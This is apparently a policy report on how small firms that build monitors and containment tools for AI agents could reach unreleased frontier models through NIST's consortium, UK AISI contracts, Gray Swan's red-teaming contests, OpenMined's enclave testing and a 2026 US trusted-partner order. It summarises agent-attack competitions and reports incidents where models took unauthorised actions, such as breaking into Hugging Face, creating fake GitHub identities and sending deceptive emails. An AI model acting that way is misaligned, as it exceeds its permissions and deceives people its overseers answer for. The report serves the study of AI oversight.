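The institute's approval gave Scale access to government expertise and a partner it could name to customers. There is no public evidence that it gave Scale access to any unreleased model. Under the 2025 plan, each developer could decide whether to grant that access, and had several reasons to decline. It could test the model itself, go directly to the institute, or hire an evaluator that Meta did not partly own. The Associated Press notes more generally that large developers can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

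The twelve-person monitoring firm would start from a weaker position than Scale if it received the same authorisation. Scale already sold data to Google, OpenAI and Meta, so it had contracts and contacts inside the companies whose models it wanted to test. The small firm would have to approach each developer without those relationships. Under a CRADA, the institute would not pay it, and it would struggle to wait 20 months for a first publication unless other customers covered its wages.

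A containment firm would have one advantage over Scale, as long as no developer owned part of it. A young firm often needs investors, and a developer that liked its monitor might offer to buy a stake. The money could pay for years of work, but other developers might then no longer want the firm's software near their unreleased models.

A clause in the institute's agreements with developers allowing approved firms to test models would solve part of the access problem, because those firms would know in advance which models they could expect to test. There is no public evidence that such a clause covered Scale.

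## What did the US AI Safety Institute Consortium give its private members?

Scale AI had its own agreement with the US institute and also belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of companies, universities and civil-society bodies that NIST formed to develop ways of measuring AI systems. A containment firm could join the consortium far more easily than it could negotiate an agreement like Scale's, and the members included the developers whose models such firms want to use.

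### How NIST set it up

NIST called for members on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden's executive order on AI. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), any organisation could apply if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Applicants wrote a letter describing the role they wanted, their expertise and any products they would bring. NIST accepted complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and each new member signed an unpaid cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

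NIST listed 17 fields of expertise that members could offer, including AI safety, red-teaming and testing methods. Members could also supply models, data, products, infrastructure or meeting space. NIST did not promise to use any product a member proposed. A containment firm could join by offering its engineers' expertise, and a developer could do the same without supplying a model.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. It had more than 290 by December. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists five areas of work: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

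### Security firms and developers on the same list

NIST's first member list (2024) includes several firms close to the containment business. Robust Intelligence, Cranium AI and Preamble sold security tools for AI systems, while Enveil and Fortanix protected data during computation. The outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research also joined, as did developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most members were neither developers nor security firms, such as the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company.

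Some small firms took part through OpenPolicy, a company that represents a coalition of technology businesses and counted as a single member of the consortium. HiddenLayer (2024), an AI security firm founded two years earlier, and Lasso Security of Tel Aviv both announced that they were participating this way. OpenPolicy said the coalition would contribute research, benchmarks and tools. LatticeFlow AI (2024) joined directly that April and said its researchers would support the working groups.

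A coalition could save the twelve-person monitoring firm some paperwork. But the firm would depend on OpenPolicy to represent it, and its competitors could belong to the same coalition.

### What a small firm got from joining

Members could attend meetings, join working groups and comment on guidance while NIST was still developing it. They worked with government scientists from the institute and NIST's AI Innovation Lab. A small firm could explain to the people writing federal guidance how monitors fail in practice. Its influence would have been modest, though, because about 290 organisations could offer advice and the large ones could send more people.

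The working groups also gave engineers at small firms a reason to talk to developers' staff. These conversations might have led to private trials of the firms' products, but there is no public evidence that any did. The people a developer sends to discuss standards may have no say over who gets access to its internal systems.

The consortium might also have provided shared equipment. In 2023, NIST planned to make testing environments available and to evaluate "test systems and prototypes". The Fast Mode reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA planned to use its computing resources and several of its open-source tools for safety and red-teaming. It is unclear whether other members could use NVIDIA's computers. The open-source tools were available to anyone, including non-members.

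Joining also brought publicity. In its announcement, HiddenLayer quoted Raimondo and called itself the leading provider of security for AI models. Robust Intelligence (2024) announced its membership under a headline about a Commerce Department consortium "dedicated to AI safety". A cautious customer might have read such announcements as signs of government approval, although NIST had admitted members in the order they applied.

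### Did membership include access to unreleased models?

No public document gives members a right to use a developer's unreleased model. NIST's 2023 call allows members to contribute models, but does not require developers to do so or entitle other members to use them. NIST gives the full agreement template to qualifying applicants, so an individual developer may have agreed to more than the public description shows, but HiddenLayer's announcement does not mention access to any models.

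The institute's dealings with developers are stronger evidence that the consortium agreement did not provide access to new models. OpenAI and Anthropic were founding members, yet the institute signed separate memoranda with them six months after the consortium's launch. It probably would not have needed these if the consortium agreement had already covered this. NIST also did not mention the consortium when it announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements.

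The consortium's openness also made such access unlikely. If OpenAI had offered an unreleased model to all members, Anthropic, Google and Meta could have examined it too. OpenAI could have limited access to one working group, but it would still have had to check every participant's security. A private contract with one vendor would have carried less risk.

Firms could also get a closer relationship with the institute without joining the consortium. Scale was a member when it signed its own CRADA, but OpenMined also has a CRADA and is on neither the first member list nor the one NIST updated in October 2026.

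### What the members produced

At the first in-person meeting, in December 2024, members presented three pieces of work. One gave findings on how organisations could use a voluntary template to report how they manage AI risks. Another concerned how to evaluate whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The third, which is the most relevant to containment firms, assessed the difficulties in protecting models from deliberate misuse and what to do next. It covered models that developers run as a service for customers, and safeguards against hostile users.

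In its account, NIST does not name the members behind any of these results. Some security firms had described their planned contributions. Fortanix, for example, said its data-protection product would help evaluate methods for building public confidence in AI. But nothing in the public record links Fortanix or any other private security firm to a particular finished output.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing, because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, since NIST had published a summary of the December meeting. Still, NIST had promised in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent", and outsiders cannot tell from a short summary whether a small firm's advice changed anything.

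### The changes of 2025

In early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised agreement. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired report. It also asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and dropped the development of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic content. Dropping those tools changed the consortium's work, because synthetic content had been one of its five areas.

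Biometric Update described the revision more broadly, reporting that NIST had told its partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. NIST's current application page supports at least the milder account, that NIST changed the skills it looks for. As updated in October 2026, the page lists 11 fields of expertise instead of 17. Safety, fairness and red-teaming are gone, and security vulnerabilities are new.

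The twelve-person firm could still apply after this change, because it can describe an agent that exceeds its permissions as a security problem. A firm that mainly sells red-teaming could apply under testing methods. The change reflects the administration's priorities more than it affects who can join.

### The consortium since May 2026

NIST had closed the consortium to new members by December 2024 and expected to take applications again in 2025. It announced a new call for members on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and added innovation and adoption to its aims. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) described the group's research as ongoing, but two months later it wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests little had been happening.

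NIST planned six task groups, none of which has containment as its main subject.

| Task group | Subject | Possible use to a firm that monitors agents |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its requirements | A standard could tell buyers how to test a monitor |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Members could study how far results from one model apply to another |
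| Bias effects and limitations (BENGAL), with the intelligence research agency IARPA | Misinformation, information leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks on models | Work on attacks could help the firm recognise an agent that someone has hijacked |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | A template could record which risks a monitor covers |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts | Limited |
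| Chemical and biological security | Ways to measure and evaluate AI in these fields | Limited |

The member list has shrunk. NIST's 20 October 2026 update has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, so some may have declined or not yet finished the paperwork. Robust Intelligence, Cranium AI, Preamble, Enveil and Fortanix are no longer listed. LatticeFlow AI still is. The list also includes two security firms that were not among the first members, Gray Swan and Irregular (under its legal name, Pattern Labs), which both test AI systems for weaknesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft remain, and xAI now appears.

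NIST screens applicants to the consortium before offering them an agreement, which must name everyone who contributes, even informally. A new engineer cannot begin until NIST has amended the agreement. Overseas organisations, such as a British containment firm, may apply but go through the same screening.

The amended agreement also limits a member's publicity to one prescribed statement, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product or service used. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must first send NIST the draft. A firm can therefore no longer advertise its membership as HiddenLayer did in 2024, and it cannot present membership as a government recommendation of its monitor. An institute that wanted to vouch for a firm would need a different arrangement.

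### Could the new consortium bring firms closer to the models?

One provision might help containment firms. It lets NIST set up separate groups for research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). NIST would have sole discretion over who took part and would impose extra security requirements. PolicyRisk also lists cybersecurity, high-security AI data centres and monitoring after deployment among the consortium's focus areas, all of which are closer to containment than most of the six task groups.

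A small, vetted group would remove some of the obstacles of having 190 members. A developer might agree to show an unreleased model to three approved vendors, even if it would never show one to a large group of competitors. But NIST has not announced such a group, and the provision as PolicyRisk describes it does not require developers to supply anything. NIST also put off setting the requirements for classified work until after the launch. The twelve-person firm might not qualify without an employee who has a security clearance.

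CAISI also has a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Edwards reported aims to help organisations adopt AI agents securely and to make different agents work together. This is more relevant to the twelve-person firm than documentation templates are. If the initiative led to a common format for recording agents' actions, for instance, the firm could connect its monitor to a new model with less custom work. The firm could help write such a format using only the public models it already has, but it would still have to find out on its own whether the monitor worked on an unreleased model.

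Joining the consortium is still worth considering because it takes little money or time. PolicyRisk says membership is free, and NIST estimates the application form takes about five minutes. If one engineer spent a day a week on a task group, that would use less than 2% of a twelve-person firm's working time. In return, the firm would learn early what a standard might require and could argue against a test that would unfairly fail its kind of monitor.

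The firm would have to be careful about what it revealed. NIST does not treat anything in an application letter as proprietary. A CRADA can protect some commercial information later, but the firm would still be discussing its field with rival vendors and with developers able to build their own monitors. It could safely explain how to measure false alarms, for example, while keeping its detection method secret. Its competitors could use any resulting standard, whether or not they had helped to write it.

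## Which private firms have already worked on frontier models through an institute?

A few private organisations have tested frontier models for an institute or alongside one. Most of the documented cases are from the UK, because UK AISI began hiring outside firms within months of its launch and the British government publishes short notices of its contracts.

### The firms UK AISI has hired

UK AISI buys services through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Pattern Labs, a US security company now called Irregular, was one of its early suppliers. DSIT hired it in early 2024 without a competition, on the grounds that the services could "only be supplied by" Pattern Labs for technical reasons. The award notice, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (DSIT, 2024), gives no further explanation. The contract covered cyber evaluations, analysis of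 safeguards and general advice. It was initially worth £195,434, but DSIT raised the value to £293,151 in April 2024 (DSIT, 2024).

Pattern Labs won two more contracts in September 2024. This time DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, which lets a public body choose among suppliers already on an approved list, with or without a short competition. One contract, worth £459,000 (DSIT, 2024), was for designing tests of dangerous capabilities in frontier models and advising officials on how to use them. The other, worth £459,875 (DSIT, 2024), was for research into attacks on frontier systems and protections against them. Pattern Labs provided a research team that met a UK AISI researcher once a week. The three contracts totalled about £1.2 million.

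According to contract text reported by PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government IT, the systems studied under the contract for attacks and protections were to include the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. Any customer could use ChatGPT and Gemini, and Meta had already published Llama 2's weights, so Pattern Labs did not need UK AISI's help to access any of them. The list may be incomplete, but nothing in the published text suggests that Pattern Labs worked on an unreleased model.

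Gray Swan, another US security company, had a £440,000 contract from June to October 2024, also through a dynamic purchasing system. DSIT (2024) asked it for a set of private hacking exercises to measure a model's offensive skills, including simulations of a complete attack, and a benchmark showing how easily an attacker could get past an AI agent's safeguards. The notice does not specify which models Gray Swan would use, and the company could have built and debugged both products on public models.

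Faculty, a London AI company, has worked for the British government the longest. In 2023 it had a contract with the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, and DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* refers to Faculty's "unique capability". A three-month contract followed in January 2024, worth £1,054,475 according to the government's award notice (Contracts Finder, 2024). The notice lists research on jailbreaks, biological data, targeted phishing and models that handle more than text. DSIT again awarded the work directly. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, probably concerns the same award and gives the same technical justification DSIT gave for Pattern Labs.

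Faculty's next contract is more relevant to containment. Under this £298,630 contract, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025, Faculty mapped the weak points and safeguards of selected closed-source AI systems, whose weights the developer keeps private. UK AISI (2024) wanted the supplier to be a "significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team. The notice describes Faculty giving information to the institute, though "collaborator" could mean that the institute also shared what it had learned from developers.

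The order form for this work, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), also gives little sign of privileged access. It has no special terms and omits the optional security schedule, which DSIT included in another order with Faculty, placed on 20 December 2024. A developer lending an unreleased model would probably have wanted more protection than the standard terms offer, so Faculty most likely studied products that were already on sale.

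The December order is harder to interpret because DSIT redacted its subject and price. The order required Faculty to pay for computing up to a set limit, with DSIT refunding anything above it (DSIT, 2024). Faculty therefore probably ran at least part of the work on its own accounts rather than on the institute's machines.

Two other suppliers belong to research organisations and are not ordinary private firms. Turing Innovations, the trading arm of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, received £160,750 in March 2024 for work that DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* describes only in its title. Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research non-profit, won a £5 million contract to study models' cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, an entry in a commercial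 database of public contracts.

The Turing contract may have brought outsiders closer to unreleased models than the others did. The AI Security Institute uses expert red-teaming for its most intensive tests, which can take several weeks. The notice does not show whether the specialists under this contract took part in tests before a model's release.

### Tests go in, but models stay put

An institute can use a supplier's work on an unreleased model without giving the supplier access to that model. In a notice for a contract that ran from October 2024 to March 2025, DSIT (2025) explained that UK AISI needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". These evaluations are programs that a supplier can write using public models, and the institute's staff can then run them on any model a developer has lent them.

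UK AISI has made this easier by publishing Inspect, the framework it uses to write its tests, as open-source software. The twelve-person monitoring firm could use Inspect to build a set of tasks in which an agent sometimes exceeds its permissions, and sell the set to the institute to compare monitors. The institute would get a better test, but the sale would not entitle the firm to learn how its own monitor performed on a new model.

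UK AISI also gives research grants. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*. In April 2025, UK AISI announced 20 winners of its Systemic Safety Grants. It has also offered bounties for new tests, and it runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Any of these could pay a small firm's wages for a few months, but the firm would still need a developer's consent to get access to an unreleased model.

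### The competition on Gray Swan's platform

In 2025, unreleased models reached the platform of a private firm, Gray Swan, in a public contest that both institutes supported. From 8 March to 6 April, anyone could try to make AI agents break their rules. The agents had simulated tools, so successful attacks harmed nobody. UK AISI was the main sponsor and handled appeals when contestants disagreed with the automated judging. According to Gray Swan (2025), the US institute joined as a second judge on 2 April.

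The contest covered 22 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by staff of Gray Swan, UK AISI and other organisations, reports that several of the models were unreleased during the contest. One was OpenAI's o3, which joined late and went on general release ten days after the contest closed.

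Contestants had only black-box access. They chatted with code-named agents and did not know which developer's model they were attacking. As the host, Gray Swan ran the platform, kept records of the attempts and knew which model was which. Gray Swan (2025) later named 15 of the models and kept the other seven anonymous at their developers' request.

That request suggests that the developers agreed terms directly with Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped to fund the prizes, which totalled $171,800, and sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks. UK AISI paid for the contest and judged it, which may have given developers more confidence in the results, but there is no sign that it gave Gray Swan any models it held for government testing.

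Gray Swan is a containment firm by this reference's definition. Besides running contests, it sells software that stops agents from breaking rules and blocks attacks hidden in the material they read. In 2026 it connected that software to a gateway that businesses use to reach AI models, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. A record of 62,000 successful attacks on frontier models would be very useful to anyone building such a product. Gray Swan came close to what the twelve-person firm wants, since it worked with unreleased models and kept evidence of how they fail. But the contest tested the models' resistance to attack, not a Gray Swan product.

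Gray Swan has held more contests since. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempted attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. CAISI helped design the analysis and was due to receive data, including the strategies contestants used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a recurring contest between late 2025 and August 2026, with both institutes as partners.

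CAISI describes such contests as open to attacks on "AI models and defenses", so a future round could also target monitors, with contestants trying to make an agent misbehave without setting off an alarm. Gray Swan said in 2025 that it was looking for collaborators on new contests, and the twelve-person firm could suggest one. The firm would learn a lot about what its product misses, but it would have to put the product on a competitor's platform, and the developers would still choose which models to enter.

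### Testing a model that neither side can see in full

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with the non-profit OpenMined concerns ways for an outsider to test a model without holding a copy of it. OpenMined's main tool is PySyft, an open-source Python library.

In the basic version, the model's owner loads the model, or information about it, onto a server. An outside researcher sends the owner a question, and the owner reads it and decides whether to allow it, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains. If the owner agrees, the server computes the answer and returns it. The researcher never sees what is on the server. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a page on the UK government's website, describes the same arrangement for studying algorithms companies already run.

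The owner sees the question, however, and a developer that knows the test in advance could train its model to pass. OpenMined's answer is a "double-blind" test, which relies on a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the computer's operator cannot read them. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. A double-blind test goes roughly as follows:

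1. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test questions, both in encrypted form.
2. Both sides approve the program that will combine them.
3. The enclave proves that it is running that program and no other.
4. The program puts the questions to the model inside the enclave.
5. Each side receives only the results that the two agreed it could have.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. Google had already released the model, which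 belongs to a small and cheap line, so the trial showed that the method worked but not that a developer would use it for its next flagship model.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial of the method, which UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined ran in 2024. In place of Anthropic's own model, they used GPT-2, an open-source model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and they took the questions from a public biology set. The partners learned which security features were still missing, but the trial involved no confidential model or test.

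### Could a firm test its monitor this way?

In principle, the twelve-person firm could put its monitor into an enclave with a developer's unreleased model. An agent running on the model would attempt tasks, some of which would encourage it to exceed its permissions, while the monitor checked each action. The enclave would then release the numbers of violations caught, violations missed and false alarms. The firm would not see the model, and the developer would not see how the monitor works, which matters to a small vendor because a developer with access to its code might build its own version.

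The Gemini trial only partly shows whether this would work. It used questions and answers, whereas an agent needs tools, files and a simulated network, and might take hundreds of steps per task. All of that would have to run inside the enclave or connect to it safely. The developer would also have to accept software it could not fully inspect, though it could reduce the risk by letting the software send out only a few totals.

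The firm would still need records of the agent's actions to fix what the monitor missed. The evaluators in the Gemini trial could apparently read the model's answers, so the method can supply such records if the developer permits it. But a developer would risk less by permitting this for a released model than for an unreleased one.

NIST says the research under the CAISI agreement is meant more broadly to inform voluntary standards and advice for organisations that adopt AI, including on how to measure its effect on productivity. NIST names no frontier model or containment product. If the work succeeds, though, an institute could use the method to provide a kind of access to a model without handing it over, as long as the developer agreed.

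### The cases side by side

No public case clearly shows an institute passing on its access so that a firm could improve its own product. The table groups the known cases by the form of brokering they most resemble and includes Scale AI's agreement for comparison.

| Organisation | Institute | Agreement | Access level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs, now Irregular | UK AISI | Hired: three contracts, 2024–25, about £1.2 million | Public systems in one contract; not public for the others | Tests, advice and research on attacks and protections |
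| Gray Swan | UK AISI | Hired: one contract, 2024, £440,000 | Not public | Hacking exercises and a benchmark for agent safeguards |
| Faculty | UK AISI | Hired: several contracts from 2023; two of them worth about £1.35 million | Closed-source systems in one contract; level not public | Research on misuse and a survey of safeguards |
| Turing Innovations | UK AISI | Hired: one contract, 2024, £160,750 | Not public | Red-teaming by human experts |
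| Rethink Priorities UK | UK AISI | Hired: one contract, £5 million | Not public | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities |
| OpenMined | UK AISI | Closest to passing on access: joint trial with Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models | Feedback on what the method still lacked |
| OpenMined | CAISI | Closest to passing on access: unpaid CRADA, March 2026 | No frontier model named | Research under way on confidential testing |
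| Gray Swan | UK AISI and the US institute | Closest to vouching: sponsorship and judging of a contest, 2025 | 22 models, several unreleased, on Gray Swan's platform | About 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 successful |
| Scale AI | US institute | Vouching: unpaid CRADA, February 2025 | No unreleased model on public record | One chemistry benchmark |

### Who already knew the developers

Gray Swan's success with unreleased models owed a good deal to its own contacts. When it reported the results of the 2025 contest, it described itself as a partner of AI laboratories in securing their models, and three of the largest laboratories were helping to fund the prizes. It has since organised another contest with leading developers, with a $300,000 prize pool. In its account of a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty, Reflection names developers as co-sponsors but mentions no institute, which suggests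 that Gray Swan can now bring developers together without government help.

OpenMined lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among its past partners, and Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early funders. Scale AI sold training data to several developers before the US institute chose it.

There is less evidence on Pattern Labs. In 2024 it offered on its website to give "labs" confidence that nobody was stealing or misusing their work, so it was at least seeking developers as customers when UK AISI hired it. Faculty had worked for UK AISI's predecessor, which may have helped it win later contracts, but there is no public evidence that those contracts led a developer to give it an unreleased model.

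The 2024 trial with GPT-2 is the most likely case of an institute introducing a private firm to a frontier developer. OpenMined announced a partnership with the taskforce that preceded UK AISI, and then worked with UK AISI and Anthropic together. It is unclear from OpenMined's account whether it already had a relationship with Anthropic by then. If UK AISI did introduce them, the result was a technical trial, and Anthropic kept its own models out of it.

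A contract can still help a firm that has no connections. Gray Swan was working for UK AISI on a closely related problem eight months before the contest, and that work may have persuaded the institute to become the contest's main sponsor. The twelve-person firm could try the same approach by selling UK AISI a test first and asking for its support later. It would need to persuade the developers separately. Gray Swan could offer them thousands of people looking for faults in their models and a copy of everything those people found, which a vendor testing its own monitor cannot.

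## Would the US "trusted partner" process admit containment firms?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary process for the government to examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release. Participating developers can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive these models early. This is the closest that published US policy comes to official brokering of private access. A containment firm selected this way would get the model from the developer, so it would not need a share of CAISI's access.

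### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order, whose text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides.
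3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that will have early access.

The last three steps are optional for the developer. It could skip the process or choose early users on its own, as Anthropic did when it shared its Mythos model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The order also does not specify what level of access a partner gets, how long early access lasts or how to apply. Nor does it give criteria for selecting partners, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary.

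The Treasury, the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult NIST and White House officials for cyber and science policy. But NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA director consults before designating a model, and the order does not mention CAISI. Even if the twelve-person monitoring firm had spent a year getting to know NIST's scientists through the consortium, those scientists might have little influence over the selection.

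A rejected firm would also have little recourse, because under section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### Does containment fit the stated purpose?

Section 3 gives the purpose of early access as "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and banking, whose failure would do serious harm. A bank that uses a covered model to find holes in its own software clearly fits that purpose. The twelve-person firm would instead use the model to learn how to stop it from exceeding its permissions.

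"Secure innovation" could cover this work, since the order does not define the phrase and a developer whose agents break out of their test systems is hardly innovating securely. The events of July 2026 also connect containment with infrastructure. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an internal failure at OpenAI became an outside attack on another company. A better monitor at OpenAI might have protected Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had changed nothing.

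UK AISI had a similar problem that month. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, similar to what the twelve-person firm sells, to catch such behaviour earlier.

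In a related memorandum on 5 June, Trump told national-security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum also directs the Defense Department, the NSA and others to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The research service says this could include joint testing and research. This might give a containment firm an easier opening than section 3 does, though the firm would probably be working on systems the government already uses.

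The rest of the order supports a narrower reading. Section 2 directs CISA to help get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, to public agencies and to operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. These provisions suggest that early access is mainly meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. A containment firm's work would not patch a hospital's software, and it might take longer than that head start.

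Other official material has the same emphasis. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as its example of trusted partners, and sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The White House (2026) described using frontier AI to safeguard critical infrastructure when it launched GOLD EAGLE, a programme to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. The "and" in the purpose clause could also count against the firm if officials decide that a partner must serve both aims.

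Officials could also point to a containment failure involving an outside company. Nolan relays a report that Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, misconfigured the test that led to Meta's accident. Irregular emphasised that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. That distinction matters technically, but an agency deciding whom to trust with an unreleased model may care more that an outside firm made the mistake.

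Containment work therefore fits the order's wording, but officials following its examples would probably choose infrastructure operators first. Firms that protect model weights have the strongest case under the text, because one of the aims in section 1 is protecting American intellectual property from theft. But these firms would gain little from early use of a model, since their work depends on access to the computers that store it.

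The twelve-person firm could improve its chances by approaching an operator. A utility admitted as a trusted partner might run the new model as an agent on its own network, and would then need a way to monitor it. If the firm supplied the monitor, it would see how its product performed on a covered model, and the benefit to infrastructure would be obvious. This would work only if the utility's terms allowed a supplier to see the model's actions, and those terms are not public.

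### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff presented the final version to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that leading developers had not seen details before the meeting. Both accounts could be right if the developers had seen the draft but not the final version.

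Even the companies at the meeting may not have a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, says the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they were essentially relying on memory. The framework is apparently unclassified, but the official told Axios that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. One objection, given in the article's title, is that secrecy favors incumbents, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had denied any interest in "picking winners and losers". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. As of early December, the White House does not appear to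 have released the text, named any partners or explained how it selects them.

Adam Conner directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an earlier article from 4 August, cites sources who say that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which matters little to a containment firm because anyone can download and study those without being a trusted partner. The classified cyber threshold might even help the firm, since a model that is good at hacking is also a hard test for a sandbox or monitor.

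The timing is less helpful, because officials encouraged developers to submit models as close to public release as possible. A trusted partner would therefore see a nearly finished model, perhaps after the developer's staff had been using it for months. But the July accidents happened during internal testing. So although the twelve-person firm could still tune its monitor for customers before the launch, it would get access too late to protect the developer during the model's riskiest early tests.

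Containment firms do not appear to be among the companies that have seen the framework, although there is no full public list. The twelve-person firm cannot check whether it qualifies, or even whether a firm can apply. Axios reported in September that companies inside the process also had unanswered questions, including how to engage the government and who reviews the models.

The firm does not know what security it would need either. During the government's review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If trusted partners face similar requirements, a small software company might have to rent a secure facility before starting work.

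Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says it is unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. That uncertainty also matters to private firms abroad. The order does not limit partners to US organisations, but after UK AISI itself lost early access in September, a private British firm could not count on admission.

### GPT-5.6 and its partners

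OpenAI released a model to trusted partners before the framework was finished. At the government's request, it limited its 26 June preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this statement, which does not make clear whether officials chose the partners or only received their names.

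Other accounts give the government a larger role. The Next Web (2026), citing a Politico report, described roughly 20 "government-approved partners". According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the federal government had vetted the partners. No public list appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether a containment firm was included.

The preview was also short. Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The twelve-person firm might have had time to run its monitor once and find the worst faults, but probably not to fix them and test again. If later previews are as short, partner status would be most useful to firms that have their tests ready before a preview starts.

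### Has the voluntary process become licensing?

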